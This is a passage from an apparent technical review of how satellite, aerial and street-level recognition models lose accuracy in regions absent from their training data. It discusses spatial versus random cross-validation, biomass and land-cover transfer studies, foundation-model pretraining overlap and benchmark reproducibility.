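Streets far from the training data also tend to have less familiar layouts, which might explain part of the drop in accuracy. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping*, separated the effect of layout from that of memorised places. They compared validation scenes within five metres of a training scene with scenes farther away, and selected the two groups so that their road layouts were equally similar to those in the training set. On nuScenes, MapTRv2's typical error in the shape of the road was 25% larger in the distant group, and MapQR's was 57% larger.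 Memory of particular places therefore matters even when the layout is equally familiar. On Argoverse 2, the difference for MapTRv2 was only 7%.

Road layout has a large effect of its own. Hubbertz and colleagues also made a split with dissimilar road layouts in the training and test sets. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 64.0 on the original split and 34.1 on this one, even though about 5% of the new split's validation scenes were within five metres of a training scene. On two location-based splits by different research groups, it scored 49.5 and 57.6. A developer who reports one score for "unseen areas" could therefore have changed it by up to eight points by drawing the boundary differently. Keeping training and test places apart also does not guarantee that their contents differ.

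### Forest biomass in central Africa

A random split can make a model look useful even when its inputs contain almost none of the information it needs. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, found an example in maps of forest biomass (the weight of living trees per hectare). Two widely used maps of the tropics had good validation statistics but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa.

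Ploton and colleagues reproduced the usual method with unusually good data. They derived the biomass of 28,225 one-kilometre squares from forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil. They tested it by cross-validation, in which developers divide the data into several parts, or folds, and hold out each in turn for testing while they train on the rest.

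With ten random folds, *R*² was 0.53, so the model accounted for roughly half of the variation in biomass. Its typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Biomass in the region is correlated between places up to about 120 kilometres apart, so the researchers then formed 44 folds from geographic clusters up to 150 kilometres across. *R*² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the average biomass everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes.

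Clusters can still touch at their edges, so Ploton and colleagues ran a stricter test. They picked single test squares, removed all training squares within a chosen distance, and retrained the model each time. When they removed no squares, *R*² was about 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 with a removal distance of 50 kilometres and was practically zero beyond 100 kilometres.

The model scored well on the random folds, but a second random forest that received only the coordinates of each square did about as well at every distance. The researchers also found that the satellite and environmental variables could locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The combination of rainfall, temperature and terrain evidently indicated a square's approximate location, so the model could estimate biomass from nearby training squares without learning how forests with different biomass look from space.

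Analysts often check whether a model's errors form a spatial pattern, but that check would not have caught this, because the errors under random cross-validation showed no such pattern. Training a model only on coordinates is a more revealing check and takes little compute. For a published world map of nematode worms, random cross-validation had given an *R*² of 0.86, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 with coordinates alone.

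Ploton and colleagues say that other ways of using the same sensor might do better, and overfitting was less obvious when they used linear models, so the result is not evidence against satellite data in general. They say the two earlier maps are likely to be very uncertain far from their training data, but they do not claim that the maps are necessarily wrong.

### The dispute over blocked cross-validation

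Should developers then always separate training and test data by distance? Roberts and colleagues had recommended blocked cross-validation wherever data have this kind of structure. In every case they tried, it was "nearly universally more appropriate" than random cross-validation for predicting new data or new conditions. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, disagreed, and began from what the accuracy of a map means. For a map of *N* cells, with a predicted and a true value in each, the typical error is

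RMSE = √( (1/N) × sum over all cells of (predicted − true)² )

A map's overall accuracy depends on all its cells, including those right beside the training data. Drawing test cells at random, with known probabilities, and finding the true value in each gives an unbiased estimate of that accuracy. Spatial autocorrelation doesn't bias the estimate, because cells close to training data turn up in the sample as often as they occur in the map. Blocked cross-validation tests only cells far from the training data, so it overstates the error of a map in which most cells have training data nearby.

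Wadoux and colleagues took an existing biomass map of a large part of the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth, so they knew a model's real error everywhere. They drew training sets of 500 cells that were evenly spread, random or clustered, 500 times for each pattern. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the even and random patterns but too optimistic for the clustered one. The two spatial methods they tried were too pessimistic for all three. A separate random sample of test cells gave the correct error on average for every pattern.

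Random and spatially blocked cross-validation can both give the wrong error rate for the same map. Suppose a building detector misses 10% of buildings close to its training images and 30% of those 50 kilometres away, and that 80% of the buildings on the map are close and 20% are far. The detector misses 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% of all buildings. A random split of clustered training data gives an estimated miss rate of 10%, and blocks separated by 50 kilometres give 30%.

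The two camps agree on more than the title of Wadoux and colleagues' paper suggests, since the paper's own simulation shows that random cross-validation overstates the accuracy of a model trained on clustered data. They differ mainly in what they want to measure. Blocked cross-validation estimates how well a model predicts at a distance from its training data, which is what Roberts and colleagues mean by new data. A random sample of test cells shows how accurate one finished map is over its own area.

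*Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) tests several kinds of cross-validation for species maps directly against later, independent observations of a plant and a fish. Random splits overstated AUC by up to 0.16. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a place where the species occurs above one where it does not, so 0.5 is chance.) Blocks as large as the range of the autocorrelation removed most of that bias. This supports the case for blocking, though with only two species.

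Often nobody can collect a random sample of the map, and the real situation lies between a dense network of training points and a wholly new region. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend fitting the test to that situation. One such method is nearest-neighbour distance matching, which works as follows:

1. For every place where someone will use the model, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
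2. Divide the training data into folds, and for every point measure the distance to the nearest point outside its own fold.
3. Choose the folds so that the two sets of distances have distributions as similar as possible.

In the example above, about 80% of the test buildings would then be close to training data and 20% far away, and the estimate would be about 14%. The matched folds resemble random folds when the training points are spread at random over the map, and large blocks when the model has to work in a separate region. Linnenbrink and colleagues measure where a case falls between these two by the difference between two distributions: the distances between neighbouring training points, and the distances from the places of use to the training points. The larger the difference, the more the model has to extrapolate.

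If the relief organisation's country A is 500 kilometres across and country B is 2,000 kilometres away, matching cannot reproduce that distance, however country A's data are divided. Distance is also only a proxy for difficulty. Linnenbrink and colleagues acknowledge that different relationships may apply in a new region, and matching cannot reveal such concept shift because every fold uses country A's labels. Holding out large blocks or whole provinces would still give the organisation a more realistic figure than a random split, but a random sample of labeled places in country B would be better.

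### What studies of natural hazards report

Floods, fires and other natural hazards are a good test of practice, because the next disaster will often strike somewhere new. Farajpoor and Narimani searched the literature in November 2026 and examined how 137 studies had tested their models. Of these, 98 (72%) reported some test on a new event, region, time or sensor. Far fewer used one for the headline evaluation, meaning the test behind a study's main reported result:

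| Headline test | Studies | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 48 | 35% |
| Held-out event | 31 | 23% |
| Held-out time | 27 | 20% |
| Held-out region | 25 | 18% |
| Spatial block | 7 | 5% |
| Held-out sensor | 2 | 1% |

A study can appear in more than one row. When a test's description was ambiguous, Farajpoor and Narimani chose the more conservative category, and they present the counts as a description of these studies rather than an estimate for the whole field. Even so, a flood model's headline accuracy usually does not measure its performance in a new region, though the same paper may well contain better evidence elsewhere. The audit recorded only whether a study included a test in a new setting, so the 98 studies include both models that failed there and models that passed.

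A random split is the right design for some of these studies. If an agency has labeled a thousand random points across one river basin and wants a map of that basin, a random split can estimate the map's accuracy. But the score can mislead another agency that uses it to predict how well the model will work on its own river.

### When the pretraining archive contains the region

Even if developers keep a whole country out of the training data for a task, the model may have already trained on images of it. Developers first pretrain geospatial foundation models on large archives of Earth observation data, then adapt them to particular tasks. In one common form of pretraining, the network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of satellite images. This needs no labels, so an archive can easily include countries where nobody has outlined any buildings.

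Suppose developers adapt a geospatial foundation model with labels from country A and test it in country B, which they describe as held out because they used none of its labels. The model may still have been trained on thousands of images of country B during pretraining and learned features that suit its roofs and soils. If so, country B is not strictly a held-out region. Farajpoor and Narimani warn that keeping the test data separate during adaptation does not show that the place or period was absent from the pretraining archive. Two of the ten studies in their audit that adapted a geospatial foundation model used a held-out region for the headline evaluation, but that label alone does not show whether the region was new to the model.

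Whether the overlap inflates the score depends on what the score is supposed to show. If the relief organisation wants to use the model in country B, the test is fair, because the model will have the same advantage from pretraining when it is used there. The same score is misleading as evidence about country C if the archive has no images of that country. A test on a past flood can mislead in a similar way, because the archive may contain images taken during that flood but cannot contain images of next year's.

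To find out, someone has to compare the places, dates and sensors in the archive with those in the test set, and Farajpoor and Narimani recommend that developers publish this information. They also recommend training the same network from random starting weights as a comparison. That shows how much pretraining helps, but not how much of the help comes from having seen the test region. Measuring that share would take a second round of pretraining without the region's images, which is expensive for a large model. Testing in a region that the archive does not cover is cheaper, if there is one with labels.

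## What satellite and aerial transfer studies found

Models tested on satellite or aerial images from a region absent from their training data lose anywhere from almost none to most of their score. The same model can do well in one new region and badly in another. Some of the largest reported drops come from tests in which the sensor and the labeling rules also changed, so the change of region may not account for all of the drop.

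### Solar panels from California to Connecticut

An early practical trial involved rooftop solar panels, whose locations are hard to find in public records. In *Mapping solar array location, size, and capacity using deep learning*, Malof, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network called SolarMapper on more than 400 square kilometres of images from three Californian cities. People had outlined 16,000 solar arrays in these images. In cross-validation on those cities, the network reached an F1 of 0.76 at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

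The researchers then wanted to map all of Connecticut, more than 14,000 square kilometres on the other side of the country. They expected the network to perform poorly and unpredictably there because of differences in vegetation, roofs, light and camera angle. They therefore labeled 15 square kilometres by hand, about 0.1% of the state, and fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on those labels. Inspectors who checked the results in two towns found an F1 of 0.85.

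The network did not necessarily work better in Connecticut than in California, because the inspectors counted any overlap with a real array as a detection. They also worked from images with the predictions already drawn on them, which is much faster than labeling from scratch but may make it easier to overlook arrays the network missed. In a separate check that did not depend on the inspectors, Malof and colleagues estimated the generating capacity of the panels in each Connecticut municipality. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with published figures after they removed one outlier, so the transfer worked at least for town totals.

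Malof and colleagues give no score for the original network in Connecticut, so the size of the loss without local labels is unknown. The trial may be somewhat encouraging for a relief organisation that can label a small area of country B, but it provides little evidence about how well a detector would work there unchanged.

### A benchmark scored on its worst region

FMoW-WILDS, one of the satellite datasets in Koh and colleagues' collection, is a shared benchmark for measuring regional differences in accuracy. Models classify each image as one of 62 land uses, such as school or shopping mall. The dataset has 523,846 images from 16 years and five world regions. Training images come from earlier years and test images from later ones, but every region appears in both. The main score is accuracy in the model's worst region, because a good average can hide a poor result in one region. In Koh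 and colleagues' example, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

The model had trained on African images too, so this difference of 22.5 points is not a transfer gap. The training set may have included too few of those images, or African land uses may be harder to recognise from above. The collection also cannot be used to estimate how often a change of place lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which the shift clearly did. An appendix describes five others in which it did not.

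Later work has raised the worst-region score a good deal. Crasto (2025), in *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift using Location Encoders*, reached 53.8%, which put the method at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. The method gives the network a separate output layer for each world region and weights their predictions by how closely each region is related to the place in the image. An earlier version identified that place only by continent. Crasto used its longitude φ and latitude θ instead, in the form

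(sin φ, cos φ, sin θ, cos θ)

With this encoding, places just east and just west of the 180° meridian count as neighbours. Crasto found that simply adding coordinates to the image features before an ordinary output layer did not help. Worst-region accuracy was 47.5% with them and 47.6% without them.

The 47.6% from standard training is already 14.8 points above Koh and colleagues' result for Africa. Crasto started from CLIP, a general vision model pretrained on captioned images from the web. This different starting network, along with other differences in training, seems to have helped more than the location method, which added 6.2 points. The location method also slightly lowered average accuracy, from 67.1% to 66.1%.

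In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) compared domain generalisation methods, which use special training procedures to make a model work on unfamiliar data. Their dataset, DSGR, lets researchers train on one or several world regions and test on others. Recent methods performed about equally, and all of them weakly. Standard training that started from CLIP was highly competitive and surpassed some of the most advanced methods. For object detection, Al Emadi (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, found that training on several source regions gave better results in new regions than training on one. Developers who want a model to work in new regions may therefore gain more from a good starting network and varied training data than from a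 special training procedure.

### Land cover from Europe to Korea and the American West

Çağlar and Temizel trained 17 network designs on European satellite images to assign each pixel to one of seven land cover classes, such as trees, crops or water. When they tested the networks, the best F1 score was 83.0% in Europe, 58.3% in South Korea, and 66.4% in California and Nevada.

The network designs ranged from 2.6 million to 117 million parameters, and each lost between 14 and 27 points of accuracy when moved to a new area. The best and worst designs were five to seven points apart in any one area, so choosing a better network would have recovered only a fraction of the loss.

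The results for one of the strongest designs, MaxViT, show how much the choice of metric matters:

| Test area | Pixel accuracy | F1, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| South Korea | 82.5% | 58.2% |
| California and Nevada | 65.7% | 66.4% |

The model's F1 was lower in South Korea, but its pixel accuracy was far lower in California and Nevada. Trees, which networks recognise easily, cover 59% of the Korean pixels and keep the accuracy there high. In California and Nevada, about a third of all pixels are wrong, so the errors must affect common classes. Shrubland is a likely cause, because it covers much of Nevada but makes up only 1% of the European data. Even in Europe, no design exceeded an F1 of about 52% on shrubland.

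The European model might be good enough for a forester who mainly needs to know where Korea's trees are, but it would not be for a planner who wants all seven classes.

Çağlar and Temizel divided the European image patches so that the training and test sets had the same class proportions, but they did not draw the two sets from separate regions. The European score may therefore benefit from nearby training patches, which would make the gap between Europe and Korea look larger. The labels come from ESA WorldCover, a global map derived from satellite images, so the scores measure agreement with that map. If the map is less reliable in Korea than in Europe, more correct predictions could count as errors there, which would also widen the gap.

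### Building changes in France, Texas and Christchurch

Transfer between two datasets can work in one direction and fail in the other. In *FOTBCD*, Moubane (2026) compared three datasets for building change detection, the task of marking where buildings have appeared or disappeared between aerial or satellite images of the same place from two dates. The FOTBCD dataset has about 28,000 image pairs from 28 French departments. LEVIR-CD+ has 985 pairs from 20 areas of Texas, and WHU-CD consists of one very large pair from Christchurch, New Zealand, taken before and after the 2011 earthquake.

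Moubane trained the same network on each dataset with the same settings and tested it on all three. The scores are IoU:

| Training data | Tested in France | Tested in Texas | Tested in Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.818 | 0.298 | 0.697 |
| Texas | 0.300 | 0.737 | 0.543 |
| Christchurch | 0.342 | 0.730 | 0.894 |

In Texas, the network trained only in Christchurch, New Zealand, was almost as good as the one trained locally. In Christchurch, the network trained in Texas scored 0.35 below the local one. The French network did fairly well in Christchurch but failed in Texas, where it scored less than half as much as the Christchurch network.

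Each column keeps the test data fixed, which is the comparison Koh and colleagues recommend. The Texas images are evidently not too difficult, because training in either Texas or Christchurch prepares a network for them. Something about the French training data must therefore transfer poorly to Texas. Resolution alone cannot be the reason, because the French and Christchurch images both have 20-centimetre pixels, while the Texan images have 50-centimetre pixels. Labeling may be part of it, since the French labels include demolitions as well as new buildings, while the Texan labels focus on construction.

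Moubane argues that geographically diverse training data improve transfer, but the scores only partly support this. The French network averaged 0.50 on the two datasets it was not trained on, compared with 0.42 for the Texan network and 0.54 for the Christchurch network, which was trained on the least diverse dataset. That ranking depends heavily on the Christchurch network's score of 0.730 on the Texan dataset, which is inconsistent with the large drops Moubane describes between those two datasets. Someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on it. Moubane's company also licenses a larger version of the French dataset commercially, which is another reason to want independent results.

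The 0.818 for France shows successful transfer between regions. Moubane's test images came from three departments that supplied no training data, and people had checked the labels by hand. The score therefore measures performance in held-out regions, although the comparison treats it as the score on familiar data. The network had varied training data from 25 other departments, and one agency supplies all the images and building records for the country.

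### Harder places and unfamiliar places

The 25-point drop in South Korea may be due both to the difficulty of Korean land cover and to its unfamiliarity to a network trained in Europe. Separating the two effects would require a model trained in Korea, and Çağlar and Temizel do not report one.

A study of forest biomass, from August 2026, includes the missing comparison. Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation*, used about 16 million samples from 11 countries, states and provinces. Their labels are biomass estimates from GEDI, a laser instrument in orbit. For each of three target regions they trained the same network in three ways:

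- only on data from outside the region
- only on data from inside it
- on all the data

The researchers then tested every version on the same held-out tiles in the target region. Subtracting the error of the network trained inside that region from the error of the one trained outside it shows how much error the lack of local training data adds.

The first results are for a network given ordinary measurements, including satellite images, radar, terrain and a map of tree height. The error measure is root-mean-square error (RMSE), in tonnes per hectare.

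| Target region | Trained outside | Trained inside | Trained on all data | Cost of no local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 40.79 | 31.42 | 31.47 | 9.37 |
| South Asia | 79.28 | 77.17 | 73.65 | 2.11 |
| South America | 42.40 | 28.85 | 27.77 | 13.55 |

The middle columns show that local training data would have lowered the error by almost a quarter in Africa but by less than 3% in South Asia. South Asia was the hardest region, but the lack of local data mattered least there. Without those columns, the results would be very misleading. The network trained on all the data had an error of 53.73 over the whole test set. Compared with that, the 79.28 in South Asia looks like a serious failure of transfer, and the 40.79 in Africa looks as if the network had improved by moving to an unfamiliar continent.

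This changes how someone should respond to a poor score. A forest agency in Africa or South America would probably benefit greatly from collecting local labels. An agency in South Asia would gain little from local labels with these inputs, and would do better to look for more informative inputs. It might also decide that nobody can yet map biomass there accurately enough for its purpose.

A region's difficulty depends on the training data as well as the place. In South Asia, the network trained on all the data did better than the one trained only on local data, so the local network's errors probably came from having too few examples as well as from the difficulty of the forests. Measured against the pooled network, the increase in error from having no local data there rises from 2.11 to 5.63 tonnes. The comparison also doesn't equalise the amount of training data. A network trained inside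 one region will usually have fewer samples than one trained on the rest of the world, so each local sample may be more useful than the table suggests.

Adding data from elsewhere to local data made little difference in Africa and improved results by less than 5% in the other two regions. Once a developer has enough local labels, foreign labels may add almost nothing. The choice of foreign data becomes important when local labels are missing.

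### Changes of sensor and labeling rules

Sialelli and colleagues could isolate the effect of place because the measurements and labels came from the same sources everywhere. Many transfer studies instead train on one public dataset and test on another. This takes little effort, but two datasets from different places usually differ in other ways too.

*IMACS* (2022) tested two models on each other's datasets. One had reached 93.3% accuracy on land use images of European cities, and the other 95.1% on a dataset from the United States. On the other's dataset, counting only the classes the two had in common, the European model scored 38.7% and the American one 23.06%. These are among the largest losses in the literature. But the datasets also differed in sensor and resolution. The European one consists of satellite images with 10-metre pixels, and the American one of aerial photographs with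 pixels of about 30 centimetres, so separate houses on a residential street are visible only in the American images. Either model would probably have lost much less accuracy if it had been tested across the Atlantic on images from the same type of sensor as its training data.

Domain shift can occur even between two towns in the same country. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Generative Adversarial Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) examines a common test in which a model trained on aerial images of Potsdam labels images of Vaihingen, another German town. Vegetation is green in the Potsdam images but red in the Vaihingen images because the sensors differ. Resolution and the appearance of some classes also differ. The paper rates the effect of resolution as low for every class and finds that each of the three differences has little effect on cars and paved surfaces. A single overall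 score would not show that some classes transfer well.

A time gap between training and test data can also raise error. When Sialelli and colleagues tested their network on 2020 measurements, its error was 52.20 tonnes per hectare after training on data from 2020 and 59.12 after training on data from 2019 from the same regions.

Çağlar and Temizel avoided much of the problem by preparing the data for all three areas with the same software, from the same satellite and the same global map. Their losses of 17 to 25 points are therefore better evidence of the effect of place than the much larger losses in *IMACS*. The losses in cross-dataset tests are a useful warning for the relief organisation, since it may well have to use a different satellite in country B, but it can't tell from them whether to look for better images or for local labels.

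### Do geospatial foundation models close the gap?

A geospatial foundation model might transfer better than a network trained only on the source region, because the foundation model's pretraining archive usually covers the whole world. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMEarth-Bench*, with Africa as the held-out region. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on labels from the rest of the world for five tasks: predicting forest biomass, three soil properties (nitrogen, organic carbon and pH), and the presence of 100 mammal species. They then compared scores in Africa with scores on a random sample of places elsewhere.

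Despite their global pretraining, all the models did significantly worse in Africa on four of the five tasks, the exception being biomass. Soil nitrogen and organic carbon were especially hard to predict there, even for models that could use several kinds of sensor data.

Gordon and colleagues also trained an ordinary network without pretraining, using all 12 kinds of data in the benchmark, including radar, climate and land cover maps. With all the training labels, it ranked first overall on the random test and fourth in Africa. The drop suggests that some pretrained models had learned something useful about Africa, most clearly for soil organic carbon and pH. But the network still beat most of the pretrained models there, so the choice of inputs mattered at least as much as pretraining. On some soil tasks, however, two of the pretrained models did worse in Africa with several data types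 than with optical satellite images alone, perhaps because the extra data led them to fit patterns specific to the other continents.

The benchmark has no model trained only on African labels, so it cannot separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Its score for biomass and soil adds another complication. *R*² compares the squared error with the natural variation in the region:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true values)

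Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 4 in both the source region and Africa. If the variance is 10 in the source region and 5 in Africa, *R*² falls from 0.6 to 0.2 although the predictions are equally close to the truth. A gap in *R*² may therefore partly reflect a difference in how varied the soils are.

Equal biomass scores in Africa and elsewhere do not prove that the models lost nothing by having no African labels. Some regions are easier to predict than others, so comparing their scores can hide or exaggerate the loss from missing labels. Sialelli and colleagues found a lower error in Africa than over their whole test set, yet African labels would have reduced the error in Africa considerably.

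Sialelli and colleagues offer the more direct test of whether pretraining reduces the loss. They repeated their comparison with embeddings from AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite observations as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square. They also tried a version with land cover, slope, aspect and coordinates added. These are the errors in tonnes per hectare:

| Target region and inputs | Trained outside | Trained inside | Cost of no local data |
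|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, embeddings | 35.08 | 29.17 | 5.91 |
| Africa, embeddings with additions | 33.72 | 29.13 | 4.59 |
| South Asia, embeddings | 99.34 | 69.44 | 29.90 |
| South Asia, embeddings with additions | 80.85 | 69.50 | 11.35 |
| South America, embeddings | 32.05 | 25.62 | 6.43 |
| South America, embeddings with additions | 32.02 | 25.56 | 6.46 |

In Africa and South America, the embeddings with additions roughly halved the increase in error from having no local data. Without any African labels, the network's error came within about 7% of a conventional network's error with them. This is a substantial benefit for users who cannot collect labels.

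In South Asia the embeddings gave the best results of all when local labels were available and the worst when they were not. A network that used only the embeddings had a 25% higher error than one that used ordinary measurements. The excess came from forests with high biomass, and the added inputs removed most of it. Sialelli and colleagues looked for the cause in land cover, terrain, the unfamiliarity of the embeddings and the way GEDI converts tree height into biomass, but none of these explained it. A developer who had tested the embeddings only in Africa and South America would have had good reason to expect them to work in South Asia too.

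Sialelli and colleagues got a more favourable result in a separate comparison with biomass figures from forest inventories, research plots and airborne lidar in many countries, averaged over squares ten kilometres across. Their network, trained on labels from only 11 areas, had an error of 44.79 tonnes per hectare, compared with 45.77 for an established map that the European Space Agency had calibrated globally. About 78% of the reference plots lay within 1,500 kilometres of a training sample, and averaging over such large squares hides local errors. The comparison is still good evidence that a model with informative inputs can produce useful regional figures far from the places that supplied its labels.

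AlphaEarth is unusual among geospatial foundation models. Sialelli and colleagues tested 13 of them, and only AlphaEarth and TESSERA did better than a conventional network given the full set of ordinary measurements. Both summarise a year of observations, whereas most of the others work from a single image. The test covered all regions together, so it compares overall accuracy rather than how well accuracy holds up in new places.

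Some methods also adapt a model to the new region without labels. Gordon and colleagues propose one in which the network reconstructs all 12 kinds of data for a small batch of places in the target region. The reconstruction errors are used to make a few adjustments to the network's weights before it makes its prediction. This produced statistically significant improvements on all five tasks, in Africa and elsewhere. But the models still underestimated high values of biomass, nitrogen and organic carbon, which are rare in the training data and often matter most to users.

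### Why published scores are hard to compare

Comparing published results is a risky way for a buyer to choose the best model for transfer. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, apparently with the same method. Most of the scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points, but in 47 cases they differed by at least five points, and in 18 of those by at least ten. CROMA, for example, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on the same task of mapping cashew plantations.

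A ten-point difference between a European score in one paper and an African score in another could therefore have nothing to do with geography. The papers also used 401 benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. Because 39% of the papers released no model weights, outsiders often cannot rerun a test in their own region.

Several of the same researchers then built software to run such comparisons under fixed conditions. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used it to test 100 models on 20 datasets. General vision models were competitive with geospatial ones on ordinary colour images and high-resolution mapping, but geospatial models did better when images included wavelengths beyond visible light. For example, the geospatial model OlmoEarth scored 88.8 for mapping floods in multispectral satellite images, compared with 76.3 for the general model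 DINOv3. On a dataset of aerial images, DINOv3 led by 56.3 to 45.7. This fits the good results that Crasto and Al-Emadi and colleagues obtained with CLIP, and it means a developer working with colour photographs should not assume that a geospatial model is better.

Before a network receives an image, the software rescales the pixel values using averages from either the new dataset or the model's original pretraining data. Switching between the two changed scores by up to 37.5 points, more than most of the geographic losses described above. Suppose the relief organisation runs the detector in country B and finds a loss of 20 points. If its software rescales images differently from the mapping agency's, the organisation could blame country B's roofs for a loss caused by its own data preparation. To rule this out, it can first run its software on the agency's test images from country A and check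 whether it reproduces the original score.

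## What street-level and object recognition studies found

Cameras and lidar at ground level record things that satellites show poorly or not at all, such as stoves, minibuses and antelopes. To recognise such an object, a system usually has to find it, judge its size and name it, and several research groups have worked out which of these steps fails when a system is used in a new region. Most of their scores date from 2018 to 2024, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

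### Household objects in Europe and Africa

For more than a decade, researchers have measured progress in object recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and on harder variants that use sketches, artistic renditions or unusual poses. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) asked whether this progress carried over to ordinary homes around the world. They tested 98 models on two sets of photographs that people had taken and labeled in their own households: DollarStreet, with 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE, with 61,000 images from six world regions.

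For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a straight line to the models' scores against their ImageNet accuracy. The slope gives the points gained on the benchmark for each point gained on ImageNet. It averaged 1.44 on three of the harder variants and 0.53 on DollarStreet, a ratio of 2.7. Richards and colleagues put the overall ratio at about 2.5. Across the whole range of models, accuracy rose by 63 points on the harder variants, 34 on GeoDE and 19 on DollarStreet. Scores on the standard tests were also approaching the maximum. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that CLIP, the general vision model that also did well on satellite images, scored 88.9% on artistic renditions.

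Models generally did best on photographs from Europe and worst on those from Africa. These are the differences in accuracy between the two, in percentage points:

| Model | DollarStreet | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets (an older family of networks), average | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| Best CLIP model | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Vision transformer (a newer design) | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| The same transformer, last layer retrained on DollarStreet | 5.5 | 1.6 |

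Richards and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on DollarStreet more than tripled between the weakest and the best models. The increase is partly arithmetic, because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap between regions. Accuracy improved in Africa too, but at roughly half the European rate. On GeoDE the two regions improved at similar rates, and a higher ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap. The evidence for a widening gap therefore comes only from DollarStreet, but both datasets support the weaker claim that better ImageNet scores had not closed it.

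Neither figure strictly measures a transfer gap, because the models had trained on web images from many places and some objects may be harder to recognise in African homes. Income also plays a part. Kalluri and colleagues note that images like those in DollarStreet highlight differences between countries that stem from income.

More training data and larger models did not reduce the gap, although the error bars were too wide to show a clear trend. Most training techniques that help on standard tests narrowed the gap on one dataset and widened it on the other. Choosing training data more carefully worked better. DINOv2, a mid-sized model trained on curated data, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points.

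In the experiment behind the last row of the table, Richards and colleagues kept all the features of a vision transformer and retrained only its final layer, which turns features into class names, on part of DollarStreet. Accuracy on the rest of DollarStreet rose from 23% to 77%. Much of that gain may have little to do with geography, because retraining also taught the model DollarStreet's categories in place of ImageNet's. The result on GeoDE is more informative. Although the model was not trained on any GeoDE images, its accuracy there rose from 65% to 77% on the classes that the two datasets share, and the regional gap shrank by two-thirds. The existing features were evidently good enough to recognise many of these objects, and the errors came largely from how the original final layer matched features to names.

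### What is known about newer vision-language models

It is unclear whether this pattern still holds for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, which answer questions about images in ordinary language. The closest recent evidence comes from a different task, working out where a photograph was taken. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models scored up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56.3%. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were close to 100% accurate in regions such as North America and Australia, but sharply less accurate in countries with less training data or less distinctive scenery.

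These results show that what models could infer from a photograph still differed greatly by region in 2025, but they do not settle whether object recognition did too. A model can name a stove correctly without being able to identify the country it is in, and some landscapes are hard to place however much training data a model has had. A direct answer would require running current models on DollarStreet and GeoDE. Because both datasets are public, their images may now be in the models' training data, so new photographs would make a cleaner test.

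### From the United States to Asia

Kalluri and colleagues trained the same network separately on American and Asian photographs from the website Flickr, which makes it possible to separate the difficulty of a place from its unfamiliarity. One of their benchmarks, GeoPlaces, covers 205 types of scene, and the other, GeoImNet, covers 600 types of object. The scores are percentages of correct first guesses:

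| Benchmark | Trained and tested in the US | Trained in the US, tested in Asia | Trained and tested in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces | 56.4 | 36.3 | 49.6 |
| GeoImNet | 56.4 | 37.0 | 60.4 |

The transfer gap is about 20 points for both scenes and objects, but the causes differ. For scenes, the Asian test appears to be harder, since even the locally trained network scored 6.7 points lower on it than the American network did on the American test. The remaining 13.4 points come from having no Asian training data. That effect may be larger than measured, because the Asian training labels for scenes came from users' tags and are noisier than the American ones. For objects, the Asian test was if anything easier. The lack of local data lowered the American network's score there by 23.4 points, more than the whole transfer gap, even though the Asian network had fewer than half as many training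 images.

Losses also varied by object type. They were smallest for food such as bottled water and ice cream, which looks much the same in both places. They were larger for animals, whose surroundings differ, and for equipment, whose design differs. In one example, the American network based its answer on the right part of the picture, an oil lamp, but classified it as a bouquet.

Unlabeled photographs from a new region are easy to collect, and researchers have developed many methods for using them. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a network trains on labeled images from a source region and unlabeled images from a target region. A common approach adds a second classifier that predicts an image's region from its features, and trains the network to produce features that make this prediction impossible. Researchers hope that if the features no longer differ between regions, a decision rule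 learned from American labels will also work in Asia.

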